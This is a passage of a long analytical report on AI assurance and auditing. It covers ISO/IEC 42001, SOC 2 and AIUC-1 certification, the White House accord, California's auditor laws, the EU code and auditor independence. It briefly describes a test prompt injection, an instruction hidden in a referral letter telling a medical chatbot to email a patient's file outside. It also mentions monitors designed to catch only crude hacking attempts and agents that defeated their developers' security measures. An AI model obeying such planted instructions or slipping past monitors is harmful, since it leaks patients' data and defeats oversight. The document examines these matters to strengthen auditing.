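Suppose the developer tests every new version of the chatbot on 1,000 heart-attack cases and releases it only if it misses fewer than 50. The auditor picks three recent releases and finds the test results and a manager's approval for each. When the auditor asks about a version that failed, staff show that they held it back and fixed it, and the developer gets its certificate.

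A competitor with the same certificate allows no more than 10 misses. If the chatbots perform about as well in real use as in the tests, the first could miss almost 500 of 10,000 patients with heart attacks, while the second would miss about 100 at most. The hospital could not tell them apart by their certificates, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a maximum error rate for diagnosing heart attacks.

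The auditor might well ask how each developer chose its limit and where the test cases came from, since the standard also covers risk and data quality. But auditors do not normally rerun the tests. If most of the cases came from men, and nobody noticed, the hospital would not learn from the certificate that the chatbot was worse at diagnosing women.

The certificate is still useful. If a doctor finds a dangerous answer, a certified developer should be able to establish which version of the chatbot produced it, who approved that version and how it was tested. A developer without such procedures might have an equally accurate chatbot but take much longer to find the fault. But the hospital has to read the certificate's scope, because a company can have just one office or product line certified and leave out the team that makes the chatbot.

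### The firms entering from security and accounting

Schellman is an accounting firm in Tampa, Florida, that specialises in cybersecurity and compliance. It was the first certifier ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and it also sells security audits and red teaming of AI systems. In February 2026 it became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents (Schellman, 2026).

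Smaller accounting firms have followed. ANAB accredited Sensiba in May 2025, and AARC-360 announced its own accreditation the following January in *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026). The largest firms are selling AI assurance too. PwC UK (2025) launched independent assurance over companies' AI controls and described it as distinct from its existing advisory work. A year later, Deloitte (2026) announced a package that combines assurance with advisory work, including help redesigning a company's controls.

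A firm that redesigned a client's controls and then reported on them would be judging its own work. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, made the same point about evaluators that help design the controls they review (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*), though Schellman sells the accredited assurance that Desai recommends. Accountants, unlike AI start-ups, have long had ethics rules against reviewing their own work. Those rules don't stop a firm from advising one client and auditing another, and Deloitte did not explain in its announcement how it would keep the two services apart.

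It is hard to establish how far these firms shaped the standards they now apply. The foreword to ISO/IEC 42006, in the preview from ISO (2025), credits the committee SC 42 and names no companies or individuals. Deloitte says it works with standard setters but does not identify them. Schellman and A-LIGN, another compliance auditor, rely on their experience of auditing companies when they argue publicly for stricter rules. That experience is relevant, but it does not show that their staff sat on the committee.

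BSI has the clearest dual role, since it publishes the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006 as the national standards body and sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, American, Dutch and British accreditation bodies have all accredited it to do this certification. The British accreditation is new since the autumn of 2025, when UKAS, the British body, was still developing its scheme.

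When BSI launched the British edition, it warned that "hundreds" of firms in the UK were offering AI assurance and that many of the services came from AI developers. National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers* also reported BSI's concern about a shortage of qualified auditors. These are good reasons to have rules for certifiers, but stricter rules also help BSI's business by making it harder for unaccredited firms to compete. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN acknowledged this kind of benefit in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut.

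### SOC 2, AIUC-1 and the accountants' joint offering

Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report, which covers a company's controls over its information systems. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, writes the criteria, and licensed independent accountants apply them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every examination covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

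A Type 2 report on the chatbot's developer might show that the accountant checked 25 former employees and found that one had kept access to patient records for a week after leaving. This is useful to the hospital, but it does not show whether a stranger could talk the chatbot into revealing those records.

AIUC-1 deals with that sort of failure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in July 2025 for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or changing files. AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements, grouped under security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Contributors include the Cloud Security Alliance, Google Cloud, Cisco and researchers at Stanford and MIT.

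In the assessment, an outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. For example, a tester might give the chatbot a patient's referral letter with a hidden instruction to email the patient's file to an outside address. If the chatbot sends the file, it has failed to resist a prompt injection, an attack that uses text the agent reads to control its behaviour.

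In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certification together. They called the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Combining them makes sense, because one covers the company's ordinary controls and the other covers the agent's behaviour. But "comprehensive" goes too far, because neither is a clinical trial. A hospital would still need to find out whether a chatbot's diagnoses were good enough for its patients.

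| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI work | A company's controls over its systems and data | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Author of the requirements | SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee | AICPA | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Who does the assessment | An accredited certifier | A licensed accountant | AIUC tests the agent, and an approved auditor reviews the evidence |
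| Who checks the assessor | A national accreditation body | State licensing boards and other accountants, through peer review | AIUC |
| Result | A certificate | An accountant's opinion and a description of the tests | A certificate |
| Repeat checks | Smaller audits each year | Usually a new report each year | Tests every quarter and an audit each year |

The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (isaacobannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Future SOC 2 reports may therefore include more about AI even for companies that do not buy AIUC-1.

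### What quarterly retesting can catch

A new model or tool can undo a safeguard that worked before. Suppose AIUC tests the hospital's chatbot in January and the developer switches to a new model in February. The next quarterly test, in April, could reveal that the new model follows instructions hidden in referral letters. With only a yearly test, the hospital might not learn this until the following January. Quarterly tests do not replace continuous monitoring, though, because the fault could still go unnoticed for two months.

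The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest and find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. The chatbot's developer could get a version certified that only answers questions, then sell the hospital one that can also change prescriptions.

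AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba. This lets it respond to new attacks much faster than an ISO committee could. But two agents certified nine months apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which edition each one passed.

### AIUC's several roles and the case for insurance

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its approval process involves scrutiny of an auditor's work. In summer 2026 Sensiba received provisional approval, then audited Cresta, a customer-service AI company, while AIUC observed. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation that November. Accreditation bodies such as ANAB also watch certifiers at work. But ANAB does not own ISO/IEC 42001 or profit when more companies buy it, whereas AIUC earns income from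 its standard whenever another auditor begins to sell it.

Announcements by the company and its customers do not always make clear who does what. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for accounting firms, announced a certification "conducted by Schellman". According to Schellman, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes a report. Fieldguide's wording could lead readers to think that an outside accounting firm made the final decision.

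Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder and chief executive, was an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani had been chief operating officer of the evaluator METR. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that AIUC had raised $15 million and that its investors included Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder. Many companies build agents on Anthropic's models, so AIUC may have to test products that use them. A small personal investment is unlikely to change a test result, but buyers should know about it.

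Kvist argues that insurance rewards safety, because a company whose agent passes the tests could get better terms, just as a driver pays less to insure a car with airbags. AIUC's founders also say they have a reason to test strictly, because AIUC would lose money if an agent it certified caused expensive harm.

The strength of that incentive depends on who pays the claims. Suppose an agent fails its tests, and AIUC would lose a $30,000 fee by refusing a certificate. If it certifies the agent anyway and insures it for up to $1 million, and the flaw adds four percentage points to the yearly chance of a full claim, the expected cost is:

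0.04 × $1,000,000 = $40,000

In this case AIUC would lose money by being lenient. But if a partner insurer covered half of each claim, AIUC's expected cost would fall to $20,000, less than the fee it kept. AIUC told Goldman that it was working with insurance partners but could not yet name them. Buyers could better judge AIUC's incentives if it published how much of each loss it bears.

Insurance also creates a financial incentive to prevent harms only if they lead to claims. If a customer-service agent publishes credit-card numbers, the customers will probably find out and demand compensation. But a patient may never know that a chatbot made a slightly worse diagnosis, in which case the insurer would lose nothing and have no financial reason to look for the problem. The insurer would also pay no more than the policy's limit, even for a much larger disaster.

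Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid for their own ratings and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's insurance is a real difference from that arrangement, but the difference is untested. If a vendor bought a certificate without a policy, AIUC would collect a fee and take on no insurance risk.

ElevenLabs, an early certification customer that sells voice AI, says that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements. *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that a voice agent for property inquiries was certified in four weeks, after more technical testing and some strengthening by ElevenLabs engineers. This speed may be reasonable, since re-examining the same built-in safeguards for every customer would be wasteful. The extra work also suggests that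 the process improved the agent. But the safeguards may behave differently once a customer adds its own tools and data, so each agent still needs its own attack tests.

### Whether different assessors would reach the same conclusion

Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and two colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington interviewed 15 practitioners and experts for a study of whether AI assurance should become a profession. The interviewees broadly agreed that the purpose of assurance is to check claims about the performance and risks of AI systems and the organisations behind them. They also agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk.

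They disagreed about how much of each an assessor needs and how to apply it. A lawyer and an engineer could therefore both claim to be qualified AI assessors and find different faults in the same hospital chatbot. The lawyer might ask whether the hospital had a legal basis for using patients' records, while the engineer might try to make the chatbot reveal them.

The interviewees were also divided about standards. Some wanted them to make clear what an assessor has to cover. Others said that in practice standards often narrow the work, since an assessor with a fixed list has less reason to pursue a problem that isn't on it. Groves and colleagues recommend both general standards and separate ones for particular uses. They also want qualifications with different tracks, so that someone who assesses medical AI would have to show different knowledge from someone who assesses social media.

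Interviewees generally supported certifying or accrediting assessors, but they disagreed about who should do it and warned that it might not make the work more consistent. The British government's plan to start with individual professionals could help a hospital find someone competent, but it would not protect an assessor whose employer had agreed to a narrow scope or too few days, because firms make those decisions. UKAS accredits firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, but this covers only one kind of assurance, so it does not fill the gap.

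The study's sample is too small to show how common these opinions are, and it relies on what people said about their work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical test. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a prototype method for assessing an AI system from first idea to everyday use.

Under their method, the assessor first uses a chart to establish who is responsible for what at each stage. The assessor then interviews those people using prepared questions, examines the data, models and test results, and rates the system against a table of good practice. The final report recommends improvements. The assessment covers both how people built the system and how well it works, unlike an audit limited to a company's procedures.

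The researchers tried the method on two real systems, one that labelled business documents at a large private company and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the method was usable in different organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. They concluded that assessors need some flexibility, and that it matters when in a system's life the assessment happens.

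These results suggest that the method is usable, but they do not show that different teams would apply it consistently. The researchers who designed the method also carried out both trials, so they already knew what each question meant and what a good answer looked like. A stronger test would give several unconnected teams the same system and compare their ratings. If one team rated the housing tool's data as mature and another rated it as poor, the shared table would have standardised only the format of their reports.

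Kim and colleagues also want assurance to be constructive, with assessors working with staff to reduce risks throughout a project. This would probably make systems better, but it mixes helping a client with judging it, which some New York auditors insisted on keeping separate.

### Comparable certificates and box-ticking

Certificates make some comparisons easier. A hospital with 30 possible suppliers cannot interview every engineer, but it can quickly see which companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A public registry also helps, such as the one run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. It already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 the alliance announced that listed companies could display an AIUC-1 mark (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The alliance contributes to AIUC-1, so a listing in its registry should not count as a second, independent endorsement. New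 York never created a similar registry for its hiring audits.

Companies may learn to produce the documents a certificate requires and do nothing more. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and effects on society. Buyers who ask only whether a certificate exists give suppliers little reason to choose a demanding auditor. Zeltser also writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The AICPA has posted a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. The allegations are unproven, but SOC 2 is a mature system with licensed accountants, and AI certificates are much newer.

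A shared list of requirements is better than none, because without one every developer could choose both the assessor and the questions. But a buyer can't tell from a pass whether a product is excellent or barely adequate.

AIUC could do more about this than most certifiers because it runs the technical tests itself. It could run the same attacks on similar agents and publish how often each agent failed. A hospital might then learn, for example, that one chatbot leaked records in 2% of attempts and another in 0.2%, which would be more useful than seeing two identical certificates. AIUC would have to keep some attacks secret, as Scale AI does with its DualChem questions, and vendors with poor scores might switch to another certifier.

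## The White House accord, California's laws and the EU code

Companies usually buy AI certificates to satisfy their customers. Governments had asked assessors for advice for years, and in 2026 they gave AI companies more reasons to hire those assessors. Six companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors, California passed two laws on who may audit AI, and the European Commission began working out how to score the evaluators that the EU's code of practice calls for. None of these measures requires every frontier developer to get an outside audit.

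### What the six companies promised

President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but did not sign.

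Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent committee of the company's board would receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

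Under this wording, the outsider checks controls, which is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit than to SecureBio's tests of a model. Suppose a developer runs a monitor that searches its agents' records for hacking attempts but is designed to catch only the crudest ones. If it catches those every time, an auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.

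### Deadlines without definitions

The accord originally had no deadlines, but members of the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies at a meeting on 3 December. The White House's list of companies that day had SpaceX in place of xAI; Musk runs both. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce how it will put technical controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

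The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor that starts in December could help write the standards and might improve them, but it would then be checking its own work.

The auditor deadline also covers only hiring. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signs a contract on December 31 has kept its promise even if the first report takes two years.

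METR takes no fees from developers, so it is unclear whether working with it counts as "hiring" it. The original accord required only that a company work with an outsider, so METR's reviews could presumably count. But nobody has said which of OpenAI's four assessors meet the commitment, and the case for counting Goodfire is weak.

The accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, how much an auditor may see, or whether the public will learn the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will have a large say in what the audits cover.

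Audit sellers soon pointed out these gaps. Schellman's chief executive, Desai, wrote in November that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and independent review of auditors' work. In the Federal News Network article, Sullivan of A-LIGN also called for rules for auditors.

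Like BSI, both firms would gain from stricter rules, especially over research non-profits that have never needed accreditation. But Desai concedes that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, an awkward admission for a certifier. The main complaint is plainly correct, and readers can check it against the accord, which is one page long.

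### California's register of auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September 2026, three weeks before the accord. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California, which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor would therefore need to register before checking whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that SB 53, a 2025 state law, requires it to publish. SecureBio's virology test of GPT-6.2 Astra probably would not count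 as a covered audit, because it measured the model and not the developer's compliance.

Registration mostly requires disclosure. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), an applicant provides its contact details, the laws it audits against, its certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that refers to standards such as ISO's or NIST's. The list doesn't include a test of the applicant's ability to audit AI.

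The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A registered auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This rule would have applied to the METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic, if the assessment was a covered audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

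Auditors also cannot review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. A broader rule bars an audit if any financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic might violate that rule, but the state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, has not yet interpreted it.

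Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of these requirements and answer to the California Board of Accountancy instead. The exemption makes it easier for accounting firms such as Schellman to enter the market than for specialist evaluators.

After each audit, the auditor gives the company a signed report that covers the audit's scope, results and limitations, how to fix any faults, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The digest mentions no duty to publish this report. The public will be able to look up an auditor and report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the state's attorney general.

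Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that the bill was premature because the field had no objective way to judge an auditor's quality. According to Citizen Portal, Bennett warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". Bennett was speaking about an earlier draft, but the final law addresses only part of the objection, because two registered auditors can cite the same ISO standard and still test very different things. A supporter of the bill told the same committee that business would not work without audited financial statements. That is true, but financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check the figures against.

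### Independent verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher, voluntary rank for auditors that can show the agency they are expert in assessing AI risks. The state will designate them as independent verification organisations. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had earlier proposed a state commission to write minimum and more advanced standards for AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law has no commission. The agency will set criteria for the assessors and draw on existing standards.

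The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a verification organisation to charge market rates to the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. Apollo Research adopted almost the same two rules for itself in 2025. The law also requires the agency to consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the company in its operations and management. It does not limit how much of an assessor's income may come from one developer.

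Each verification organisation will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes to its governance or funding. These reports will help outsiders judge the organisation, but they need not include its findings.

Assessors will also keep advising the government. The agency can consult auditors and verification organisations about the criteria, and it must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An evaluator could therefore help shape the criteria for its own designation. This is reasonable because the field is small and few other people know what a good evaluation involves. But the agency should publish who attended and what they asked for, as New York did with many of the comments on its hiring law.

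Neither law requires an AI company to buy an audit, but SB 813 gives companies a reason to buy one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The lawyers' summary on Mondaq suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor and advises investors to ask whether a target company has had one.

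Suppose a chatbot misses a heart attack and the patient's family sues its developer. The developer could cite its audit as evidence that it took care. But the family's lawyer could ask to see the report, and might find that the auditor had warned about this failure. A cautious developer may therefore prefer a narrow audit, which it can show a court and which is unlikely to turn up anything damaging.

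The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws and argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws could lead to duplicate audits, but SB 813 requires the agency to accept audits prepared for similar purposes where it can, so a developer with a good SOC 2 report may not have to pay for the same work twice.

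### What the governor's experts recommended

On 18 September, Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which moved the deadline for the designation criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and brought the opening of the register forward to 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029. The order's preamble refers to people who had apparently tried to use AI products to create bioweapons, and to AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures.

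Newsom also asked Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield for advice. Nelson and Goldman had worked in the White House, Reich had advised the US AI Safety Institute, and Hadfield designs legal and regulatory systems for AI. The agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later.

The recommendations go much further than the September laws. The state would set baseline safety standards, and frontier developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures. They would have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators unredacted findings, UA.News' *California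 proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a model, subject to later court review.

Unredacted reports would solve part of the problem METR encountered at Anthropic. An official with no stake in the developer's success would see the evidence the developer wanted removed, even if the public did not.

The experts also want the state to be able to revoke a licence if an assessor loses its independence or expertise. They suggest that it consider having officials assign evaluations to assessors instead of letting developers choose. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

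Another proposal would help fund a public computing service called CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. But this would make outside scrutiny slightly more expensive when the state wants more of it, and it would raise nothing from evaluators that charge no fee.

The recommendations are not binding and need legislation. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will be in office when the 2027 deadlines arrive. During the campaign, Becerra supported funding CalCompute, but that is little evidence of his position on the rest of the plan.

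### When the EU code calls for outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers that could harm society on a large scale, from the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for a company to show that it does so. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act by other means. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but signed the much less demanding White House accord.

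Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They agree to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time. They then send any evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or explain why no outsider took part.

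There are two exceptions. The first lets a company skip the outside evaluation if, for the risk in question, the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. This avoids repeating expensive work for a minor update, though the developer initially decides whether the update is minor.

A company can also go ahead without an outside assessment if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but could not appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a great deal because the field is so small and specialised.

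The AI Office is now trying to settle which evaluators count as qualified and independent. On 15 July 2026 it held an online workshop on a system for scoring them. It had chosen 20 organisations through a public call, partly for their experience in testing general-purpose AI models, and experts from 19 of them took part. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal that evaluators should know the relevant field, be skilled at evaluation, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

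Workshop participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. Those criteria will determine which business models survive. If any fee counts as financial influence, Apollo and Accenture could score badly and METR well. If fees count only when they make up a large share of income, Accenture could do better than Apollo, whose testing work comes mostly from OpenAI. The AI Office published its workshop report on 21 October and described the contents as current views that may change.

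Strict criteria also leave fewer qualified evaluators, which makes it easier for a developer to say truthfully that it searched and found none. With a score instead of a simple pass or fail, the office could accept a somewhat less independent evaluator when the alternative was no evaluator, provided that it told readers so.

### How the three compare

| | White House accord | California's 2026 laws | EU code |
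|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Voluntary, with no legal penalty | No duty to buy an audit, but from 2029 only registered auditors may sell audits tied to state law | Voluntary to sign, though the duties in the AI Act behind it are binding |
| Qualification | Undefined | Disclosure for the register, and state criteria, still to come, for verification organisations | Expertise, skill and independence, with a scoring system in development |
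| Access | Undefined | Left to the assessor and the company to negotiate | Developers promise adequate access, information and time |
| Publication | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | Audit reports go to the company, while verification organisations report to the state on their methods and funding | Evaluators' reports go to the AI Office |

The EU code has the most demanding terms for developers, while California's laws regulate assessors more closely than the companies they assess. It makes some sense to regulate assessors before making audits mandatory, since a state that requires audits will need auditors it can trust. New York took these steps in the opposite order.

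A developer could not easily satisfy the accord, California's laws and the EU code with one assessment. An outside test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would serve the EU code, but it would show little about whether the developer's internal controls work, which is the accord's focus. An audit of those controls would show little about what the model can do. This is partly why Mondaq warns that California will not automatically treat audits done under other frameworks as equivalent.

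None of the three, the White House accord, California's laws or the EU code, guarantees that the public will see a finding the developer dislikes. In the EU, a regulator should at least see it, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots would still depend on what the developers chose to release.

### Whether the law should require audits

Some members of Congress want to write AI testing requirements into federal law through the Frontier Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September for a committee vote, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June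 2026, also had a subtitle on independent verification, so the idea is likely to return.

Bauer-Kahan argues for mandatory testing because developers may otherwise test only to reassure the public, without sincerely wanting to find problems. A law would also cover companies that never volunteer, and assessors with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because of this worry.

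Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and in a Carnegie Endowment survey in the spring, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. This support doesn't show that required audits would be done well.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is more doubtful. One of its researchers, Matt O'Shaughnessy, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to meet a legal requirement. This can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. For example, an engineer who has asked for help may volunteer that a safety monitor is often switched off, but in a legally required audit may have a lawyer in the room and answer only the questions on the form.

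The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment in principle. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), its researchers warn that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential risks or protect AI companies more than people. They cite New York's narrowly scoped hiring law as an example. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), they add that it is still very hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what its designers want. A law that named a particular test could require companies to keep passing it long after researchers had found a better one.

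The warning about minimal compliance is sound, but it also applies to voluntary schemes. A company can meet the accord's December deadline by signing a contract with an undemanding auditor. SB 813 doesn't require an audit, but it gives companies a reason to buy a narrow one in case somebody sues. Removing legal requirements would still leave companies tempted to do the minimum, and would mainly excuse those that prefer to do nothing.

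The main harm of compulsory assessment may be that staff speak less candidly. This would most affect embedded evaluators, who learn much of what they know from conversations with staff. A good law could limit the damage by protecting employees who speak to assessors and by letting assessors look beyond a fixed list. The group's guidelines also call for audits to examine the incentives inside a company as well as its technology. For instance, an assessor who learned that managers earn bonuses for releasing models on time would know which safety checks to examine first.

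California's experts would have the state set the standards and licensed assessors design the procedures, which the assessors could keep improving. This would partly solve the problem of outdated tests. But if developers could choose their assessor, the one with the easiest procedure would tend to win the work, and a mandate would bring it more customers. Having officials assign the assessors, which the experts ask the state only to consider, may therefore matter more to the quality of mandatory audits than the mandate itself.

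## A field trial in India and the question of who should pay assessors

California's experts asked the state to consider assigning assessors to developers instead of letting developers choose. The Indian state of Gujarat has tried this with pollution auditors, in a trial that began in 2009. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors who no longer depended on the factories they inspected became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits. Brundage and colleagues note that there is little other evidence on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor.

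### How fees can bias an honest assessor

Suppose the developer of the hospital's chatbot asks two assessors for quotes. One would take three weeks and write its own test cases, including many about women having heart attacks. The other would run the developer's existing tests in five days for half the price. A manager with a tight budget could choose the cheaper offer without wanting to hide anything. If enough managers do the same, the careful assessor has to test less or lose work.

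Assessors also want to be hired again. Suppose the limit is 50 errors and the chatbot gives 40 wrong answers and 20 vague ones. An assessor hoping for next year's contract might count the vague answers as correct and sincerely think this is fair. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

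The contract can leave out a part of the product that might test poorly. If the developer pays only for tests of diagnosis, the assessor can truthfully report a good result without examining how the chatbot handles prescriptions. A ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one in California's SB 813, does not prevent this.

Selling other services increases the pressure, since an assessor such as Accenture then has more than its assessment fee to lose.

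### Arthur Andersen and the credit-rating agencies

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning about financial dependence. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after concealing losses. Enron had paid Andersen $27 million for consulting on top of its audit fees, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Fox News (2015) reports that Andersen decided to keep Enron as a client after estimating that fees could reach $100 million a year and concluding that it could manage the risks.

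Andersen was also judging its own advice. It had recommended an accounting method for a group of Enron deals called the Raptors, then concluded that the method broke accounting rules. The correction contributed to a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, according to a U.S. Senate report. Andersen had repeatedly raised concerns about the Raptors but didn't make sure that the board knew. Enron's directors told Senate investigators that nobody had passed those concerns on to them.

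The fees may not have made Andersen worse than its competitors. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, examined how often about 1,000 large companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. They found no evidence that Andersen's record differed significantly from those of other large auditors. This does not show that the auditee-pays model is harmless, because the other auditors' clients paid them too. Later research on consulting fees suggests that investors trust an auditor less when it also sells a client other services, but studies disagree about whether its audits are worse.

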